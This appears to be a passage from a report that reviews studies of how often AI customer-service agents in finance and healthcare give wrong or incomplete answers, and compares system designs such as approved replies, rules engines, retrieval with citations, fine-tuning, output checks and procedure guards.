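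The rate of invented rules is easier to interpret, because an answer that contains one is wrong under any scoring system. About 3.5% of answers did. Claude, for example, told a graduate moving abroad about a student-loan exemption that does not exist. Other errors concerned real rules. Claude Haiku 4.5 misexplained a pension tax rule in a way that could have cost the user £17,500, and a Gemini model said that a mortgage payment holiday would not affect the borrower's credit score.

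The choice of models also affects the average. Free models failed 63% of the time and paid ones 49%, so about ten of the 17 models must have been free for the overall rate to be 57%. Saturn had good reason to include free models, because many consumers use only those, but a test of paid models alone would have reported a 49% failure rate. The average also gives every model equal weight, regardless of how many people use it.

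| Model or group | Wrong or incomplete answers |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, the worst free model | 82% |
| All free models | 63% |
| ChatGPT-5.6 Luna, the best free model | 56% |
| All paid models | 49% |
| Claude Opus 5 with reasoning, the best overall | 39% |

Models failed more often on harder questions, according to Professional Adviser's *AI models give inaccurate financial advice 57% of the time* (2026). They failed 46% of the easiest questions, which covered general financial knowledge and needed no calculation, and 88% of the hard ones, which combined several tax rules with precise figures. Claude Opus 5 failed 67% of the hard questions, and some models failed 99%. The overall rate of 57% therefore depends on the mix of easy and hard questions.

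The failure rate on easy questions seems to conflict with Vereckey's more favourable account of general advice. The scoring rule may explain part of the difference, because an answer that sensibly advises building up savings before investing fails if it omits one required warning.

For a bank, the comparison between models is more useful than the average. Banks pay for every reply, so small, cheap models such as Haiku 4.5 are attractive for customer service. Haiku 4.5's 82% error rate is a reason to test a small model on complicated questions before letting it answer them for customers, though the rate doesn't predict how the model would perform with a bank's documents. 金融界's *AI理财答错57%！最强模型也没过关* (2026), a Chinese summary of the Financial Times's coverage, reports that newer models generally did better than older ones, so these rates will go out of date, as the scores on the simulated bank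 did.

### What consumers do with the answers

For the FCA's *AI Consumer Research*, the research firm Yonder surveyed 5,026 British adults with bank accounts in April 2026. Of these, 16% used AI for at least one personal-finance task, such as budgeting or reviewing a pension. Among those users, 72% had it summarise or explain information and 61% had it suggest what to do. About a quarter had uploaded personal data or documents, such as bank statements.

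Among people who used AI while shopping for a financial product, between 62% and 80%, depending on the product, said they compared its advice with other information, while between 14% and 25% said they followed its suggestion. These figures are self-reported, so some people may have overstated how careful they were. Checking also works only if the other source is right, and when customers ask their bank to confirm a chatbot's answer, that source may be the bank's own agent.

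According to 金融界, Sarah Coles of the investment platform AJ Bell said that some clients had followed strange suggestions from AI and then asked advisers whether this had done any damage. An agent that receives such a question needs to examine the suggestion and the customer's account, and in many cases hand the conversation to a member of staff.

The FCA survey asked consumers what they could do if something went wrong after they had used a general-purpose AI tool for investment advice. Only 40% correctly said that they had no formal route to redress. Another 21% wrongly believed that they could complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service, or that the firm had to consider their complaint fairly and put things right. Among people who already used AI for personal finance, 41% held at least one of these mistaken beliefs.

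Chen reports that on 19 October 2026 the chief data officer of the FCA, Jessica Rusu, called on AI providers to attach "clear, proportionate and consistent disclaimers" to financial guidance, but that the FCA did not extend its remit to general-purpose chatbots.

If a bank's agent confirms the incorrect £25,000 ISA allowance that ChatGPT accepted, the saver can complain to the bank and then to the ombudsman. Many chatbot users wrongly assume they have the same protection.

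## How often healthcare service answers are wrong

In tests on health-insurance rules, models most often go wrong by omitting conditions or guessing at missing facts. In 2026, six models given South Korea's rules on cancer drugs judged between 78% and 89% of cases correctly. In a British experiment on medical questions, models working alone named a relevant medical condition in 95% of cases, but people using the same models did so in only about a third. There is much less public evidence on agents that answer patients without a clinician checking the reply.

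### When an administrative question becomes a clinical one

Healthcare agents receive administrative questions about coverage, bills, appointments, records and prior authorisation (an insurer's approval before treatment). They also receive clinical questions about symptoms, medicines and how soon someone needs care. A reviewer can check an administrative answer against a rule or a record, but a clinical answer may depend on something only the patient knows.

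One conversation can contain both. Suppose a patient with an injured knee asks a clinic's agent whether the insurer has approved a scan. The insurer has approved it, and the agent offers an appointment on 18 December. The patient replies, "Can we make it January? My calf has swollen up and it hurts when I breathe in, so I don't feel like travelling."

A swollen calf with pain on breathing can mean that a blood clot has reached the lungs, so this patient needs emergency care, even though they are still only asking to move an appointment. An agent that books 8 January has done what the patient asked and updated the record correctly, so it would pass a test that checks only the final database, as the simulated bank's test does. A clinic therefore has to look for symptoms in every message, even those about appointments.

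### Questions about Medicare and Medicaid

Several tests of administrative answers concern Medicare and Medicaid, two large US public schemes. Medicare mainly insures people aged 65 and over, and Medicaid, which the states run, insures people on low incomes.

*The Potential of Generative AI to Support Medicare Decision Making* (Charness, Boot and colleagues, 2025) reports the most favourable result, with ChatGPT and Bard more than 90% accurate on Medicare questions and better than the average Medicare enrollee. The conference abstract does not list the questions or say how complete an answer had to be to count as accurate. Google renamed Bard in early 2024, so the result also concerns models that developers replaced long ago.

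*AI-Powered Rules as Code* (2025), a set of experiments by the Digital Benefits Network at Georgetown University, tested GPT-4o and the web versions of ChatGPT and Gemini with questions such as "Who is eligible for Medicaid in Texas?" Two people who were not experts in the states' policies graded the answers from 1 to 5. Medicaid answers averaged 4.2 for being current and specific to the state, but only 3.0 for completeness.

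The Digital Benefits Network converts these grades to 84% and 60%. This overstates the models' performance, because the lowest possible grade, 1, becomes 20%. If 1 counts as zero and 5 as 100%, the averages are 80% and 50%. The models scored worst on questions that asked for every condition of eligibility. Across Medicaid and SNAP, the US food-assistance programme, their answers to these questions averaged 2.0 for completeness, or 25% on the scale that starts at zero.

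The researchers also asked GPT-4o to fill in a template of each state's rules. Without documents, it got none of the income and asset limits right, but it got all of the citizenship and work requirements right, which vary less between states. Giving it official documents largely fixed the errors. When GPT-4o used such documents to answer questions, its answers were generally accurate but often incomplete. All three models date from 2024 or earlier, so the scores are out of date.

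Google's search summaries made a similar error. Kiplinger's *Google's AI Overview Is Wrong About Life Insurance 57% of the Time* reports that 13% of the summaries about Medicare contained mistakes. According to one, people with health insurance through an employer could delay joining Medicare without penalty. It left out that the answer can differ at firms with fewer than 20 staff. Choice Mutual, an insurance business whose own study includes the same example, warns that people at small firms could face penalties.

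Choice Mutual also marked down a summary for describing Medicare's drug coverage as optional. That statement is true but incomplete, so Choice Mutual's error count evidently includes omissions. As an insurance business, it also has an interest in showing that people need more than a search engine.

Human advisers also leave out information. For *Accuracy of Medicare Information Provided by State Health Insurance Assistance Programs*, Dugan, Peterson and colleagues (2025) sent mystery shoppers to free US counselling services between September 2023 and August 2024. The shoppers completed 184 conversations, by phone or in person, and the researchers sorted the counsellors' answers into four groups.

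| Counsellor's answer | Average share across the questions |
|---|---|
| Accurate and complete | 40.0% |
| Accurate but incomplete | 34.3% |
| Not substantive, such as advice to contact the insurer | 18.1% |
| Incorrect | 6.7% |

These counsellors would have failed about 60% of the time under the all-or-nothing rule that Saturn applied to personal finance, even though only one answer in 15 was incorrect. An insurer that wants to know whether its agent is worse than its staff has to ask both the same questions and mark the answers by the same rule.

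Almost 40% of the attempted conversations could not go ahead, often because nobody returned the shopper's call. An agent that answers at once has an advantage in availability, provided that it declines questions it can't answer correctly. When shoppers asked whether a particular doctor belonged to a plan's network, about two-thirds of counsellors gave no substantive answer. That is unhelpful, but a wrong "yes" could leave the patient with the doctor's bill.

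### Coverage decisions with a fact missing

In *Assessing Eligibility for Anticancer Drug Health Insurance Reimbursement Using Large Language Models*, Seo, Kim and Kim (2026) tested whether models can detect when they lack the information to answer. They used the 1 February 2026 version of South Korea's national insurance rules for drugs against cervical, uterine and ovarian cancer. For each of 74 treatments, they wrote three cases: one in which the patient qualified for coverage, one in which the patient did not, and one that lacked a fact needed to decide.

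For example, the rules for one drug require that the cancer has returned and that the drug is the patient's second line of treatment. If the case mentions only that the cancer has returned, the correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell whether the patient meets the rules. Three specialists in these cancers checked the cases, and then a nurse who reviews insurance claims went through all 222. The nurse and the specialists agreed on 95% of them and settled the rest by discussion.

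Each model received the official document and an instruction that defined the three possible answers, one of which was to decline to decide. Seo and colleagues ran every case three times and took the majority answer.

| Case | Correct answers, from the worst model to the best |
|---|---|
| The patient qualifies | 93.2% to 98.6% |
| The patient does not qualify | 86.5% to 97.3% |
| A decisive fact is missing | 44.6% to 70.3% |

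When a fact was missing, the models usually assumed that the patient qualified, a mistake that accounts for 188 of the 235 errors. In South Korea the hospital pays if the insurer later refuses a claim, and a cycle of treatment typically costs about $2,200 to $4,400. Under other insurance systems the bill could go to the patient.

The overall scores depend on the share of cases that lack a decisive fact, which was a third in this test. GPT-5.4 had the lowest overall accuracy, 77.9%. It got 94.6% right when the facts were complete and 44.6% when they weren't. Customers rarely know which facts their insurer needs, so the share of an insurer's enquiries that lack one could plausibly be half. GPT-5.4 would then get only about 70% right, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model, would fall from 88.7% to about 84%.

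Instructing the models to check each condition step by step made no significant difference. Most models missed a requirement, stated only in footnotes, that limited certain drugs to hospitals with qualified specialists. Converting the official PDF to structured text lowered the accuracy of all six models, and by more than ten percentage points for the two Claude models. Operators often convert documents this way when building a knowledge base, so they should compare results before and after the conversion.

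Seo and colleagues gave the models a tidy list of facts with one missing and did not let them ask for it. A service agent can ask, but only if it notices that something is missing. The researchers did not test human reviewers on the same cases, and developers have since released newer models.

Wrongly telling a patient "no" can also do lasting harm. *Health Insurance Coverage Rule Interpretation Corpus* (2025) covers models that predict whether an appeal against an insurer will succeed, and warns that such a model could wrongly convince patients they cannot win. A patient who believes this may never appeal, in which case nobody discovers the mistake.

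### The model alone and the model with a patient

The strongest evidence on clinical advice comes from *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), a randomised experiment led by the University of Oxford. The researchers gave each of 1,298 UK adults one or two of ten medical scenarios. In one scenario, a 20-year-old student suddenly develops a severe headache at the cinema. Participants chose what to do, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and listed the conditions they had considered.

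Three doctors wrote the scenarios and agreed on the best course of action for each. Four other doctors listed the relevant conditions. Participants were randomly assigned to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+, or whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet search or their own knowledge. Each of the four groups produced 600 responses.

The models did much better without the participants:

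| Stage | Cases with at least one relevant condition |
|---|---|
| Model alone, given the full scenario | 95% |
| Model, at some point in its conversation with a participant | 69% |
| Participant's final answer | Under 34.5% |

The figure drops by about 26 percentage points from the first row to the second, largely because participants did not tell the model everything. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found that in 16, the participant's first message gave only part of the necessary information. In seven of those 16, the participant added more symptoms later.

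The share of cases in which a relevant condition was identified fell by at least another 34 percentage points between the conversation and the participant's final answer. The models suggested 2.2 conditions on average, only about a third of them correct, and participants were poor at choosing between them. In about half or more of the conversations where the model had mentioned a relevant condition, the participant didn't list one.

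The odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high for people without a model as for people with one. If a third of the people with a model succeeded, about 47% of those without one did.

The models alone chose the right course of action in 56% of cases. Participants did so in about 43%, whether or not they used a model, and they tended to underestimate how urgent the case was.

Some of the models' advice was dangerous. Two participants described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain, in very similar words. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, but the other was told to lie down in a dark room. A model also recommended the Australian emergency number to a participant in Britain.

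The participants were acting a part for £2.25 each, without the pain or fear of a real illness, and real patients might describe their symptoms better or worse. The conversations took place from August to October 2024, and developers have since replaced all three models. Bean and colleagues expected newer models to do better on medical benchmarks but were unsure whether the public would get better results with them, and they did not repeat the experiment with newer models.

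### Why exam scores predict so little

Patients give only some of the relevant facts, in any order, and then have to understand the reply and act on it, whereas an exam question includes every fact the candidate needs to choose one answer.

Bean and colleagues tested the models on 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a test based on medical licensing exams. The models typically scored above 60%, roughly the pass mark for doctors. In several cases, a model scored over 80% on the exam questions about a scenario, while fewer than 20% of the participants using it got that scenario right.

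Models struggle with incomplete information even without a patient involved. Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses* describes a 2025 study in which researchers at the US hospital group Mass General Brigham tested 21 models on 29 clinical cases, revealing each case in stages. With complete information, the models reached the correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time. But they failed to produce an appropriate list of possible diagnoses more than 80% of the time, according to TechTarget's *LLMs struggle with clinical reasoning, study finds*. A patient's first message to an agent is much closer to the early stage of such a case than to the end.

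Tests with simulated patients don't reliably show how well real people would do. When Bean and colleagues had a model play the patient, it named a relevant condition in 61% of conversations, far more often than people did. Simulated patients also did well in different scenarios than people did. They were unnaturally consistent in choosing what care to seek, and were either always right or always wrong in 26 of 30 combinations of model and scenario. Tests with simulated customers, such as Rho-Bank's, may likewise overstate how well agents would do with real customers.

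### Recent tests of public chatbots

Tests of public chatbots on medical questions have found error rates from about 2% to 50%, and much of the difference comes from the questions. In February 2025, researchers asked five chatbots 50 questions each on subjects such as cancer, vaccines and nutrition. They designed the questions to push the chatbots towards errors, and about half of the answers were problematic, according to CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time*. Researchers at Penn State found an accuracy of nearly 76% on everyday health questions. Both studies tested older models.

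*Assessment of vaccine information accuracy across large language models* (Siebielec and Raciborski, 2026) tested four chatbots on 90 multiple-choice questions about vaccination in March 2026. Gemini got 98% right and ChatGPT 86%. Those scores probably overstate how well the chatbots would answer a patient, because scores can fall a long way when models have to write their own answers, as EPRI's electricity test showed.

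An average can also hide large differences between models. In *Comparative evaluation of the quality, reliability, and readability* (2026), five models each answered 20 common questions about high blood pressure in pregnancy once. Of the 100 answers, 19 contained factual errors, and 18 of those came from Wenxin Yiyan. GPT-5 made no factual errors. The reviewers judged none of the errors potentially harmful.

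These results suggest that some newer models have good medical knowledge. They don't show how much models have improved, because each study used its own questions. At least three of the four studies also relied on prepared questions, not on patients describing their own symptoms.

### Drafts that clinicians check

Hospitals have more experience with models that draft replies to patients' messages. A clinician reads each draft, then edits, discards or sends it. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of such drafts, published between 2023 and 2025. Most used simulated messages or old ones with the patients' identities removed. In several studies, reviewers rated the drafts at least as highly as clinicians' own replies. In live pilots, which mainly used GPT-4 inside the Epic medical-records system, few clinicians adopted the drafts, and nearly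 all drafts needed editing.

The share of unsuitable drafts varies greatly by subject. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* includes a test of GPT-4 on questions to eye specialists. The specialists considered between 10% and 46% of its replies inappropriate as messages to patients, depending on the branch of eye medicine. Most of these replies contained unsuitable recommendations or had incorrect or missing information. Inappropriate replies are not necessarily unsafe, and newer models have long since replaced GPT-4, but the range is a reason to test each department's questions separately.

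The same review describes a live trial of 10,679 replies in primary care. Doctors with access to drafts spent longer reading messages, took as long as before to reply, and wrote longer replies. Some found the drafts a helpful start, while others thought they suggested appointments too readily.

*AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* (2025) describes a Dutch rollout in which 100 clinicians sent 919 messages over 16 weeks. They started from the model's draft in 58% of cases and from a blank page in the rest. They kept more than a tenth of the draft's text in 227 messages, which is fewer than half of those started from a draft and about a quarter of all messages sent.

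A plausible draft may still need changing. In one example, a patient who had recently had norovirus needed to send in a stool sample. The draft suggested waiting until the virus had cleared, which could take up to three weeks. The clinician saw that the sample was for calprotectin, a marker of inflammation in the bowel, and advised waiting four weeks.

Without a clinician, the hospital would have sent all 919 drafts as the model wrote them. Some of the discarded drafts were probably safe, because clinicians may prefer to write their own replies. Researchers commonly measure how much clinicians changed the drafts, but clinicians may edit a draft heavily just to change its tone, and they may leave one unedited because it is correct or because they didn't read it. To find out how many unsafe messages reach patients, a hospital has to check the messages it sent against the patients' records.

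### Agents that answer patients directly

Few safety results have been published for live agents that reply to patients with no clinician in between, although organisations are already introducing them. Some US states are rolling out chatbots that answer questions about Medicaid eligibility, according to Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* (2026). Advocates told Axios they had seen little evidence of safeguards, and people can lose their health insurance because of a mistake about eligibility.

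OpenAI's public service ChatGPT Health lets patients upload their medical data. MedCity News' *WaPo Columnist and CMS Official Provide Dueling Narratives of ChatGPT Health* (2026) reports opposite verdicts on its accuracy from two early users, a Washington Post columnist and a government health official's daughter who has a rare disease. Two users are too few to establish an error rate, and neither was using an agent that a hospital or insurer had connected to its own policies.

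A hospital offered such an agent will therefore depend heavily on the vendor's own figures. It should ask who ran and paid for the study, whether real patients took part, and whether clinicians read a random sample of whole conversations or only those the software had flagged. It should also ask what the vendor counted as a success, because a measure based on correctly booked appointments would count the patient with the swollen calf as a success.

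## Choosing how the system produces its answers

An operator can have staff approve every sentence in advance, let the model write the whole reply, or choose a design in between. Fixing more of the wording in advance prevents more kinds of misstatement, but the agent can then answer fewer questions. The designs below are ordered from most to least constrained. Most firms will need more than one, because a question about a complaint deadline needs different treatment from a question about why a bill has doubled.

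### Approved replies that the model selects

In the most constrained design, staff write every passage a customer can receive, and the model only chooses among them. *Hybrid AI Patterns* (Handschuh, Wiegand and Raichle, 2026) explains how to stop the model from altering the text. Software splits the approved source into numbered passages. The model receives the question and the numbered list, and returns only numbers. The software rejects any number not on the list and shows the chosen passages word for word.

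Amounts need one more step. The model writes the words before and after a gap without receiving the amount, and the software fills the gap. The software rejects any wording from the model that contains a digit, so an invented figure cannot appear beside the right one. For the household with the £1,250 back bill, the model might select the passage on the 12-month limit and write "You still owe [gap] for the past year", and the software would fill in £750.

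This design prevents invented policies and, if the account data are right, wrong figures. But an outdated passage will reach the customer word for word, and the model can still pick a passage that doesn't answer the question or omit one the customer needs. If the 12-month limit is in one passage and the exception for earlier bills is in another, the household may receive only the limit. Writers can avoid this by keeping each rule and its exceptions in the same passage.

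The main drawback is limited coverage, because the agent can't combine passages into an explanation that nobody has written. Staff also have to rewrite passages whenever a rule changes. The evidence for the design is thin. Handschuh and colleagues have not measured it, but they report results from an October 2026 hackathon entry that used the open model Apertus to generate civil-protection alerts. With a small version of the model, the official hazard term and all the facts appeared word for word in 99% of 120 alerts when software supplied the term, compared with 45% when the model translated freely. A version almost nine times the size scored 98% and 71%, so the small model gained more. The entry used a weaker form of the design, because the model still received the facts and software checked its text afterwards.

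### A rules engine or calculator

A firm can also have ordinary software calculate every figure and decide eligibility, so that the model only interprets the customer's message and words the result. Wells Fargo's assistant, Fargo, works roughly this way. According to VentureBeat's *Wells Fargo's AI assistant just crossed 245 million interactions*, the bank's software removes personal data from the message before a Google model extracts what the customer wants. AIM Research's *Fargo Handled More Than 200 Million Requests* reports that the bank's chief information officer, Chintan Mehta, said all computations stay on the bank's side. Fargo's more than 245 million interactions show that a bank can run this design at scale, but they don't show how often the answers were correct.

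For a back bill, the engine would need the date of the bill, the dates of use, any earlier bill for the same units, and any finding by staff that the customer obstructed billing. For the household's £1,250 bill, with no earlier bill and no obstruction, it returns £750. If the record of earlier bills is missing, it should return "cannot tell" and name the missing fact, so the agent can look it up or ask. This matters because, in the Korean test of cancer-drug coverage, models usually assumed a missing condition was met.

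Language models can help write the rules. In *From Policy to Logic for Efficient and Interpretable Coverage Assessment* (2026), a model turns each health-insurance policy into rules once, and software then applies them to every case. *More Reasoning Is Not Always Better* (2026) describes a similar split for clinical guidelines, in which the model converts a patient's record into values from a fixed list and a program follows the guideline. The program makes no model calls, so the same values always lead to the same decision, and answers can vary only if the model extracts different values from the same record.

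#### When an engine is worth building

Nested exceptions are a good reason to consider an engine. In *Confidently Wrong*, Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026) tested models on rules of the form "A is required unless B applies, unless C overrides B". In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 judged 61 of 68 cases correctly under an invented law on certifying spacecraft. It wrongly rejected the other seven in all ten repeats. A prompt written to fix these errors cut wrongful rejections from seven to four but added 20 wrongful approvals, lowering accuracy from 90% to 65%.

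By April most of those errors had disappeared, although the model's name had not changed. An operator who had tested the agent in March would therefore have been running a different system a month later without knowing it. The change could also have made the answers worse.

Simpson and colleagues work for Aethis, which sells a rules engine. The engine's perfect score on their 225 cases is unsurprising, because it applied the formal rules that defined the right answers. It was also significantly more accurate than each of three leading models on 949 cases from LegalBench, an outside test of legal reasoning.

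Handschuh and colleagues measured when a language model alone is no longer enough. They created interview protocols of different lengths and compared a model that applied the rules in its prompt with a combined system in which software applied the rules. The combined system decided all 770 of its cases correctly.

| Questions in the protocol | Cases the model alone decided correctly, out of 60 |
|---|---|
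| Up to 48 | At least 58 |
| 64 | 39 |
| 96 | 31 |

Of the model's 50 errors in the two longest protocols, 45 were unsafe. A strong model may be as accurate as an engine for a policy with only a few conditions. In a simple review of five documents, the model alone got all 12 runs right at less than half the cost. A supplier might still want an engine for a short rule such as the back-billing limit, because the supplier must be able to show an ombudsman how it reached £750.

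Deciding how to handle arithmetic is easier. *TaxCalcBench* (2025) found that models often calculated US income tax from percentage bands instead of the official lookup table, which made some lines wrong by a few dollars. *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* (Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2025) reported much better results from translating the tax rules into a program in advance. Newer models calculate better, but a firm that already has billing software gains nothing by having a model repeat the calculations.

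A rules engine prevents wrong calculations and skipped conditions if the firm has encoded the rule correctly. A mistake in the code gives every affected customer the same wrong answer, and a model that misreads "I moved in last May" can give the engine the wrong date. The engine covers only the rules somebody has encoded, and each rule change requires a person who understands the policy, a code update and new tests.

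### Retrieval with citations

Retrieval lets the model write its own answer from passages that the software finds, and citations show the customer where each claim comes from. It covers far more questions than approved replies or a rules engine, because the firm can use the documents it already has. The test of electricity answers by Wang and Peng includes a retrieval method called SEEK-RAG, which works in four steps:

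1. **Draft reply.** The model receives the conversation and the customer's latest question, and writes a first reply without any documents.
2. **Scene and keywords.** One small model classifies the type of enquiry, or scene, such as a tariff question or a power cut. Another extracts keywords. Both use only the latest question and the draft, so that a long conversation doesn't distract them.
3. **Search.** The software searches only the part of the knowledge base for that scene, called a sub-library. Each item scores one point for every extracted keyword it contains, and the item with the highest score wins.
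4. **Second reply.** The model receives the conversation, its draft and the winning item, and writes the reply that the customer will receive.

In their tests, Wang and Peng combined the keyword score with BM25, a standard search formula that gives more weight to rare words, and kept the five highest-scoring items.

The draft helps when customers don't know the official term. Someone who writes "my lights keep going dim" may get a draft that mentions low voltage, and those words can match the right document. The draft also adds a second model call to every reply, and a wrong guess in it can lead the search to the wrong documents. If the small model chooses the wrong scene, the search can't find the right document because it isn't in that sub-library.

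#### How a keyword search picks an expired tariff

Suppose a supplier raised the night rate on its Night Saver tariff from 9p to 11p per kilowatt-hour on 1 October 2026 but left the old page in the knowledge base. In December a customer asks, "What does charging my electric car cost on Night Saver?" The model drafts an answer stating that Night Saver has a cheaper off-peak rate. The software then extracts five keywords from the question and the draft: "Night Saver", "electric car", "charging", "off-peak" and "rate".

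| Item in the tariff sub-library | Keywords it contains |
|---|---|
| Expired: "Night Saver off-peak rate for electric car charging: 9p per kWh" | 5 |
| In force: "Night Saver: EV charging costs 11p per kWh from midnight to 5am" | 2 |

The expired page scores higher than the current one, by five points to two. The agent therefore quotes 9p and links to a genuine company document, so a charge of 40 kilowatt-hours appears to cost £3.60 when it costs £4.40. The draft made the problem worse by adding "off-peak" and "rate", two words that appear only on the old page. A model that learned the old wording in training may regularly add such words to its drafts.

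Searching by meaning can't reliably distinguish a current policy from an outdated one. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) explains that when a policy changes from "30 days" to "60 days", both versions are almost equally similar to the question. *VersionRAG* (2025) reports that, on a set of documents with several versions, accuracy was 58% for ordinary retrieval and 90% for a system that tracked which version each passage came from.

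An outdated document can also cause the model to get a question wrong that it would otherwise have answered correctly. Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, collected 317 pieces of official guidance that had since changed, in medicine, law, software and the rules of online platforms. GPT-5.5 answered 83 of the medical questions correctly without documents. When given one outdated document with each of those questions, it got 74 wrong.

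Telling the model to follow its documents made outdated documents more harmful. One Qwen model dropped 37% of its correct answers when it received an outdated document, and 75% when the prompt also told it to follow the document. The figures for a Llama model were 30% and 66%. Service agents commonly have such an instruction because it discourages invented policies, so firms that use one depend heavily on keeping their knowledge base current.

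#### What retrieval added in ElectriQ

SEEK-RAG raised the five largest models' SCC scores, which measure how well answers match and cite the rules in force, by 10.2 to 11.1 points, from an average of about 67 to about 78. Llama 3 70B and Mixtral gained almost 14 points each, reaching 76. For a supplier, this is the strongest evidence in ElectriQ that giving a model the rules improves its answers. But a fully correct answer scores at least 90, so with an average of 78, at least one answer in eight still contained an error or lacked a required fact.

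Retrieval mainly reduces errors from invented policies and outdated training knowledge. Errors from outdated documents, missing exceptions and steps in the wrong order remain. The agents in the simulated bank failed most tasks even when they had exactly the right documents. A citation helps a reviewer find such errors but does not prevent them. Keeping a retrieval system current is the job of whoever maintains its documents.

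### Fine-tuning

Wang and Peng fine-tuned the smaller models in two stages, first on a large set of electricity-service conversations and then on about 2,400 selected examples of good replies. They used three consumer graphics cards, so even a small supplier could afford the computing, though preparing the conversations would cost it far more.

| Average SCC | Four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters | Five large models |
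|---|---|---|
| No documents or extra training | 58.7 | 66.8 |
| Fine-tuning only | 65.9 | Not tested |
| Retrieval only | Not reported | 77.6 |
| Fine-tuning and retrieval | 80.2 | Not tested |

Fine-tuning alone added about seven points, and adding retrieval contributed another 14. Wang and Peng conclude that tuned small models match or outperform much larger ones. Their scores support this for the models and set-ups they tested, but there are several reasons not to base a purchase on it today.

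Only the small models were fine-tuned, so the comparison shows that a small model with two aids did slightly better than a large one with one aid. The fine-tuning also prepared the small models for this particular measure, since each of the 2,400 selected examples had to score at least 80 on SCC. An answer earns 10 points just for citing a source, so the small models could have gained their 2.6-point lead by citing one in another quarter of their answers, without getting any more facts right.

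Developers have since replaced all five large models and released newer small ones, so the gap could have widened or narrowed. A supplier that needs to run a model on its own computers has good reason to try a tuned small one, but should compare it with a current large model, giving both the supplier's own questions and the same documents.

Retrieval can make a very small model's writing worse. When Wang and Peng added retrieval to fine-tuning, BART-large and mT5-base, which have under a billion parameters, gained almost 12 SCC points. But their average ratings for overall quality fell, from 3.53 to 3.42 out of 5 for BART-large and from 3.57 to 3.33 for mT5-base.

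Fine-tuning is best for things that change slowly, such as terminology, the usual order of steps, and when to ask a question or call in staff. It is a poor way to teach tariffs, because the model may keep repeating a price after it has changed, and the firm can't delete that price from the model as it would delete a page. The firm also has to repeat the training for each new base model. However, if the firm holds its own copy of the model, a vendor can't change it without warning.

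### Free generation

With free generation, the model answers from what it learned in training. The firm has nothing to maintain and the model will attempt almost any question, but nothing in this design prevents misstatements. The model also has no access to private policies or the customer's account.

Accuracy depends on how recently the rule changed. The models that Ahmed and colleagues tested were almost perfect on medical guidance that had changed years earlier, but on recent changes Claude Opus 4.5 scored 87% and GPT-4o 76%. In Vals AI's *Public Benefits Bench* (2026), a test on US food assistance, the best model on 12 October 2026 was right 76.9% of the time. In an earlier version of the test, from June, how models used their tools mattered more than their prior knowledge.

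A firm can safely let the model generate greetings, apologies and requests for clarification freely. It can also let the model put an approved answer into simpler words if software checks the result.

### Checks between the model and the customer

Retrieval and free generation both produce text that nobody has approved, so the software needs to check it before sending it. Each check catches some errors, blocks some good answers and adds delay.

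The software splits the draft into separate claims, and a model judge looks for a passage that supports each one. If a draft says the household owes £750 and will get a refund within five days, the judge should find support for the amount but not for the refund. The software can then delete the unsupported claim, ask for a new draft or hand over to staff.

A stricter version requires exact quotations. *A decision-basis contract for auditable LLM-assisted medical billing verification* (2026) describes a system that discards any evidence the model quotes unless it appears verbatim in the patient's documentation. The system also stores the model's original verdict beside the final result, so a reviewer can tell whether the model or the check caused a mistake. However, Handschuh and colleagues found that a small open model extracted 60% of facts correctly by itself but only 45% with a strict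 quotation rule, because the rule rejected correct values.

Checking that a reply is supported by its sources does not catch outdated sources or omitted conditions. For subjects where an omission could do serious harm, the firm can list what a reply must contain. In a simple version used by Handschuh and colleagues, software records whether a reply includes the word that states the decision. An electricity supplier could require every back-billing answer to mention the amount still owed and the effect of an earlier bill.

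**Blocking unapproved figures.** *A Generative-AI Framework for Intelligent Utility Billing* (Manjunath and Pruefer, 2026) proposes a guard for electricity bills that prevents the model, as it writes, from producing any number missing from the customer's data. A second program then checks that each number in the finished text matches the right field, because the model can still put a number from the customer's data in the wrong place.

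This works only if the data contain every figure the answer needs. If the software supplies the £1,250 total but not the £750 the household owes, the model can't state the amount owed, so that figure has to be calculated before the model answers. Manjunath and Pruefer observed no invented numbers, but they tested just 30 statements based on synthetic customers, so the true error rate could plausibly be as high as about 10%. They also relied on the system's own checking program to detect errors.

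Models seldom decline to answer when they have no source, so software has to enforce refusals. The SEEK-RAG formula selects the best-scoring item even if it contains only one keyword, so the search returns something for almost any question. An operator should therefore set a minimum score and have the system refuse when no item reaches it or when the retrieved passages don't support the answer.

The medical-billing checker returns a separate result when the basis for a decision is incomplete, so a missing document does not become a "no". Handschuh and colleagues similarly distinguish four outcomes: a failed model call, a reply in the wrong format, an unclear judgement and a missing fact. The agent should try again after a failed call, but ask the customer about a missing fact. The firm needs to plan for the extra staff work that more refusals create.

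### Guards that enforce the order of a procedure

Checking an agent's wording doesn't show whether it took payment before the customer agreed. *POLICYGUIDE* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) compares two guards against such errors. PolicyGuard, an earlier system, checks actions that would change the customer's account just before the agent takes them. PolicyGuide, published in August 2026, follows the whole procedure from the start of the conversation.

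Before the service opens, a language model converts the policy into a map of steps and branches, and people check the map against the original. Before each reply, a separate model, the verifier, finds the first step the agent has not completed and gives the agent its next instruction. Ordinary software saves the position in the map for each request, so the verifier doesn't have to work it out again from the conversation.

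The verifier accepts a customer's statement as evidence of a choice, such as agreeing to a payment, but requires a result from the firm's own systems for facts and eligibility. This rule addresses the failure in the simulated bank, where agents paid out because a customer said a dispute had been approved.

Kang and colleagues tested both guards with GPT 5.4 on simulated airline, retail and telecom service desks. The table gives pass^4, the share of tasks the agent completed in all four attempts.

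| Service desk | Policy requirements that depend on order | No guard | PolicyGuard | PolicyGuide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 4.7% | 46.0% | 58.0% | 62.0% |
| Retail | 3.6% | 59.6% | 60.5% | 61.4% |
| Telecom | 54.0% | 19.3% | 20.2% | 61.4% |

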